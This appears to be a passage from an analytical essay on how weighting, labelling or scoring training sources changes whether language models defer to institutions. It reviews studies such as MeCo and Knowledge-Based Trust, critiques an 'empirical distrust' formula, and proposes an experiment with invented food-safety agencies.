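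A developer could also rely on the model to discount bad sources when it answers. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave several older models two sources to summarise and told them to ignore the unreliable one, but none did so completely. In one comparison, the unreliable source still influenced 43% of Llama 3.3 70B's summaries and 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

Newer chatbots with web search do fairly well against foreign propaganda. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six popular chatbots on 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They asked each chatbot 30 questions, two about each narrative: a neutral one and one that assumed the story was true. An answer counted as a debunking only if it corrected the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion.

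The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. They left false stories unchallenged less often than search engines did. A search engine counted as failing when the only relevant links on its first page repeated the false story. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context.

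This test doesn't isolate the effect of training weights. All six chatbots could search the web, and their developers haven't published how they weight sources. Some of the stories were probably also too recent to be in the training data. The chatbots rejected government claims, but independent fact-checkers had already debunked all of those claims, so a model that always followed reputable publishers would have got a perfect score. NPR also cites research more relevant to weighting, which suggests that including fact-checks in the training data greatly improves models' answers.

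### Labelling sources instead of reweighting them

A developer could leave the source weights unchanged but tell the model where each document came from. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this called MeCo. For the first 90% of training, every document starts with its website's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org. The model reads the name but isn't trained to predict it. The last 10% uses documents without the names, so that the model also works without them.

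A MeCo model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7 for a standard model. The standard model needed 240 billion tokens to match MeCo's score, so MeCo used a third less data. It requires almost no extra work, because most web datasets already include the addresses. Without the final stage, however, the average fell to 50.3.

The labels seem to help by grouping documents. When Gao and colleagues replaced every domain name with a random string, the average was still 56.7, so the model didn't need to know that a name belonged to an encyclopedia. The researchers say they don't know whether the model learned which groups were useful, as models did with the reliability tags described earlier, or just organised its knowledge better.

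Labels also let a user change the model's behaviour. The model scored 60.9% on a test of common-sense knowledge when the prompt began with factmonster.com, the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when it began with 4chan's address. A tester could look for disputed claims by asking the same question once with a health agency's address and once with a patients' forum's, then comparing the answers.

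Later work has found limits. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, put full web addresses before documents and matched a standard model using 40% less data, but only when the test prompt included five worked examples. Without examples, the two models scored almost the same (46.9 and 46.7). They couldn't reproduce the gain from MeCo's two-stage recipe, possibly because they used different data and a different test suite. They also found no benefit from labelling documents with quality scores from 3 to 5. A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that quality scores helped when they were about ten times finer, but combining them with web addresses gave no further benefit.

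Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, offer an explanation for the difference between short and long prompts. They generated strings of symbols from 32 artificial grammars and trained models on them, with labels that revealed all, some or none of the choices that defined each string's grammar. They then gave the models the unlabeled start of a string and measured how often the models completed it grammatically.

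| Symbols in the prompt | No labels in training | Labels for 3 of 5 choices | Labels for all 5 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 83% |

A model trained with labels gets less practice at working out what kind of text it is reading, so it needs a longer prompt to do this when the label is missing. This could be a drawback, because people often ask chatbots about disputed facts in a single short sentence. But the artificial grammars exaggerate the problem, since a short question in English reveals much more than five symbols do.

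None of these studies tested whether labels make a model defer more or less to institutions. In principle, labels could do either. They would help a model learn which claims come from an agency and which come from independent researchers, instead of blending the two. They would also make it easier to learn that everything from the agency's domain is reliable. Labels also don't determine which answer the model should give when a user's question has no label. If official pages with a wrong claim outweigh the dissent by 180 to 40, as in the earlier example, the model will probably still give the official answer.

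Labels are already in use outside small experiments. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model with 11 billion active parameters, describes labels that give each document's type, language, domain and source. *MAPLE* (2026), a study of models trained on news with geographic labels, found a modest but consistent benefit. It also suggests labelling documents with their publication dates, so that a model could match each answer to "Who is the president?" with the right period. Dates may be the most useful label for institutional errors, because they would help a model learn that a correction came after the claim it corrects.

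### Weighting by track record

Status is only a rough guide to accuracy, so a developer could try to measure accuracy directly. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google, 2015) proposed a way to do this for the whole web. The team used software to extract 2.8 billion simple statements from web pages, such as that Barack Obama's nationality is American, and then estimated how often each site was right.

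If a site has accuracy A, and a question has one true answer and n false ones, the method assumes that

P(site gives the true answer) = A

P(site gives a particular false answer) = (1 − A) / n

Nobody has marked the answers right or wrong, so the program starts by setting every site's accuracy to 80%. It then estimates which answers are true, uses those estimates to update each site's accuracy, and repeats.

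The sites' accuracy scores differed a lot from their popularity. The researchers checked 100 sites with scores above 0.9 by hand and judged 85 of them trustworthy, but only 20 of the 85 had a high PageRank, which measures popularity based on links. Of 15 celebrity gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, and all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. A developer could use these scores to give small, accurate sites more weight than famous, inaccurate ones.

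However, the method fails when most sources share an error. Each site that gives an answer multiplies the odds of that answer by nA/(1 − A), where n is the number of possible false answers and A is the site's accuracy. With ten false answers and an accuracy of 80%, that is 10 × 0.8/0.2 = 40. Suppose three sites copy an agency's wrong figure for a safe dose and two others independently give the right one. The odds in favour of the wrong dose are 40³/40² = 40 to 1. The program then lowers its estimate of the two correct sites' accuracy because they disagreed with the answer it marked as true, so their next votes count for less.

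Answering other questions correctly can give the dissenters more weight, but it may not be enough to outweigh the copies. If it raised their estimated accuracy to 95%, each dissenter would multiply the odds by 190, and the wrong answer would still be ahead by 40³/190², or about 1.8 to 1. If the program recognised the three copies as one source, the right answer would be ahead by 190²/40, or about 900 to 1. The result therefore depends mostly on detecting copies, and Dong and colleagues describe doing this for billions of sources as an unsolved problem.

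They also tried starting from Freebase, a public database of facts, instead of assuming that every site was 80% accurate. This roughly halved the error in their estimates, although Freebase also supplied many of the answers used to measure that error. Starting from a trusted database partly avoids the circularity of judging sites by their claims and claims by the sites that make them, but the method then treats any official error in the database as true.

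The choice of questions also matters, because a source can be accurate overall but less accurate on contested claims. A developer could count only disputes that evidence later settled, but there are few of these. If an agency was right in 15 of 20 such disputes, its true accuracy on them could easily be anywhere from about 51% to 91%.

### Keeping corrections and well-argued dissent

A less ambitious option is to reduce the weight of official pages that the agency has replaced. In the earlier example, with 60 corrected official pages, 60 old ones and 40 accurate independent ones, tripling all the official pages gave the right answer a share of 55%. If the developer triples only the corrected pages and counts the old ones once, the share rises to 220/280, or 79%. If the old pages are counted at half weight, the share is 220/250, or 88%.

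In most cases, this rule would need only software that matches old pages with their replacements, not a judgement about who is right. But it helps only when the newer position is better. When the CDC changed its page on vaccines and autism in 2025, the old version was the accurate one. A developer who applied the rule automatically would have reduced the weight of the correct statement. It would be safer to check whether new evidence prompted the change, or to keep both versions with their dates.

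Keeping good dissent is harder, because someone has to recognise it. *TRACE* (2025) describes a small model trained to score an article's reliability from its text, with instructions to consider factors such as whether the methods are transparent and how many viewpoints the article covers. The test articles came from different publishers than the training articles, so remembering which publishers are reliable wouldn't help. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a popular fake-news dataset, goes further and recommends collecting both true and false articles from each publisher, for example by including articles that a newspaper later corrected or retracted. A classifier trained on such data would have to use something other than the publisher to tell true articles from false ones.

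Even a good classifier would keep a lot of mistaken dissent. Suppose 50 of 1,000 dissenting pages are right, and the classifier keeps 80% of those and 20% of the rest. It would keep 40 correct pages and 190 mistaken ones, so only 17% of the dissent it kept would be right. That is much better than 5%, and may be enough if the aim is for the model to know the arguments, but it wouldn't justify repeating the dissenting pages several times. A developer could also keep the agency's replies with them, so that the model learns why most of these challenges failed.

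### Penalising authority

Brian Roemmele, a technology commentator, has proposed reversing the usual preference. His "empirical distrust" formula is

distrust term = α × (ln(1 − authority) + entropy)²

where authority runs from 0 to 1 and entropy is meant to measure how diverse and verifiable a document's origins are. The *Complete Training Guide* to one implementation sets α to 2.7 and says that the method forces models to distrust sources with high authority and low verifiability. Its scoring software raises a document's authority for citations, for mentions of institutions such as the WHO, and for phrases like "experts agree". It lowers authority for documents from before 1970.

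In this implementation, the formula can't have the effect the guide describes. The authority and entropy scores are fixed before training, so the distrust term is the same whatever the model predicts. The guide's test adds the term to the ordinary prediction loss (10.46 + 32.45 = 42.91). Adding a constant to the loss doesn't change which predictions minimise it, so the model learns what it would have learned without the term. The training data could still have an effect, since the guide's target is for 25 to 30% of it to come from low-authority sources.

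Someone could make the formula matter by multiplying each document's prediction loss by the distrust term, so that documents with higher values count for more. With the guide's scores, this would give the following weights:

| Source | Authority | Entropy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| US patents from before 1970 | 0.05 | 7.0 | 130 |
| arXiv papers | 0.50 | 3.5 | 21 |
| Wikipedia | 0.90 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
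| Medical guidelines | 0.85 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| News summaries | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.03 |

An old patent would count about 100 times as much as a medical guideline. The order of the lowest-weighted sources is also strange. Wikipedia gets more weight than guidelines or news despite having the highest authority score, because the formula squares a sum that can be negative. If the authority score of news rose from 0.75 to 0.99, its weight would rise from 0.03 to 26, more than an arXiv paper gets.

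The formula doesn't measure whether a claim is true, so it would favour truth only if old and obscure sources were more accurate. It would do poorly on the earlier cases. The WHO's denial that COVID-19 was airborne would get a high authority score, but so would the *New England Journal of Medicine* study that counted against it. Favouring documents from before 1970 wouldn't help, because none of them mentions the virus. The trial that settled the peanut question is much cited, so it would also score high on authority. Fake local news sites have few citations and no institutional markers, so they might well score low on authority and gain weight. Roemmele is right that original measurements can expose an official error that summaries repeat, but a developer could favour measurements without favouring old documents or penalising citations.

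### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have trained matched models that differ only in how much weight authoritative sources get, and measured how often the models follow institutions that are wrong. Several studies come close. Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied how reliable a source was, Krestnikov varied the structure of errors, and the state media experiment varied which articles a model trained on. Gao and colleagues varied the labels. Kumar and Chopra measured deference directly, but in finished models with different training data.

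The missing experiment could use invented institutions, so that researchers would know exactly how often each one is wrong. For example, they could invent ten agencies that rule on whether made-up food additives are safe, with 8,000 rulings each. Five agencies would be wrong 5% of the time and the other five 30% of the time. About half of the rulings should be "unsafe", so that a model can't do well by always giving the same answer.

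Each ruling would appear in ten short documents with different wording, six from the agency and four from independent writers. For half of the wrong rulings, the independent documents would report laboratory tests that contradict the agency, and for the rest they would repeat the error. Some correct rulings should also have mistaken critics who write equally well. Agencies and critics should use formal and informal prose equally often, so that the model can't identify an agency by its style.

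At about 200 tokens per document, this comes to 160 million tokens, or 0.1% of a training run like MeCo's. The researchers would mix the documents into ordinary web text and train five kinds of model:

- one that sees every document once
- two that see the agencies' documents three or ten times
- two that see the agencies' documents once but only a third or a tenth of the independent ones

The last two models have the same ratios of official to independent text as the middle two, but the ratios come from filtering out independent text instead of repeating official text. If the earlier argument is right, filtering should increase trust in the agencies more, because it removes evidence of their mistakes. All the models should train on the same total number of tokens, with ordinary text making up the difference. They should also use the same batch size (how many documents the model processes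 before each adjustment), because Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that smaller batches made models learn more from a source's reliability.

The models should have at least 1 billion parameters, since the effect of reliability tags was hardly noticeable below that. Training a model with 1.6 billion parameters takes roughly 1,500 GPU-hours, according to Gao and colleagues. Four runs of each kind would take about 30,000 GPU-hours, or $60,000 if a GPU costs $2 an hour, which a university group could probably afford.

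The researchers would test each model straight after pretraining and again after identical post-training that never mentions the agencies. They would ask three kinds of question:

1. Is a particular additive from the training data safe? With no documents in the prompt, this shows whether the model has absorbed the agency's errors.
2. Is a new additive safe, if an agency and an unknown writer disagree about it? This shows how much the model trusts the agency, especially if the tester also swaps their names.
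3. Is a new additive safe, if the prompt contains the agency's ruling and two independent laboratory tests, each of which is right 90% of the time? This measures deference when there is good evidence.

Half of the prompts for the last two kinds should state the agency's record. Otherwise, a model might follow an unreliable agency only because the training data didn't reveal enough of its mistakes.

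For the third kind of question, the researchers can calculate the right policy. A test is nine times as likely to contradict the agency if the agency is wrong. For an agency that is right 95% of the time, one contradicting test reduces the odds that it is right from 19 to 1 to about 2 to 1, and a second reduces them to 19 to 81, or a 19% chance. So a model should reject a reliable agency's ruling only when both tests contradict it. This will happen for 81% of the agency's wrong rulings and 1% of its right ones. The ideal follow rates are therefore 19% when the agency is wrong and 99% when it is right.

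The table compares this ideal with invented results for 40,000 rulings by the reliable agencies, of which 2,000 are wrong.

| | Official documents seen once | Official documents seen ten times | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow rate when the agency is right | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| Follow rate when the agency is wrong | 25% | 45% | 19% |
| Correct rulings rejected, out of 38,000 | 1,900 | 760 | 380 |
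| Wrong rulings followed, out of 2,000 | 500 | 900 | 380 |

Results like these would confirm the suspicion, because extra weight moved the follow rate for wrong rulings further from the ideal. The confirmation would be stronger if the rate rose steadily with the weight, and if the increase appeared in all four runs and persisted after post-training. But weighting would also have reduced total mistakes from 2,400 to 1,660, with 1,140 fewer correct rulings rejected and 400 more wrong ones followed. It would be worthwhile unless following a wrong ruling is more than 1,140/400, or about 2.9, times as harmful as rejecting a correct one.

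Other patterns would point to a particular link in the chain:

| What happens as official text gets more weight | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Models give more wrong official answers from memory, but reject them when both tests contradict the agency | Weighting teaches errors but not over-deference |
| Models trust agencies more on new additives, but only when there are no test results | Weighting increases trust, and evidence still overrides it |
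| Models follow the agency more even when both tests contradict it | The suspicion is right |
| The effect appears after pretraining and disappears after post-training | Ordinary post-training is enough to correct it |
| Follow rates for wrong rulings stay within about three points of each other | The suspicion is wrong, at least for models of this size |

(Three points is roughly the margin of error for comparing two models on 2,000 wrong rulings, before allowing for differences between training runs.)

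The five less reliable agencies are wrong 30% of the time, so the odds that one is right start at only 7 to 3, and a single contrary test should be enough for a model to reject its ruling. If extra weight makes models trust both groups of agencies equally, the models are responding to the amount of official text rather than the agencies' records.

A negative result would be less conclusive than a positive one, because large commercial models might learn about sources differently from small ones, and real agencies have reputations that invented ones lack. Researchers could follow up by varying the weight of real encyclopedias, journals and government pages in otherwise identical corpora, then testing the models on obscure institutional errors that predate the training cutoff. Developers are in the best position to run these experiments, because they already train small models to compare data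 mixtures. They could add the invented agencies to those runs at little extra cost, as long as some of the models are large enough to show the effect.
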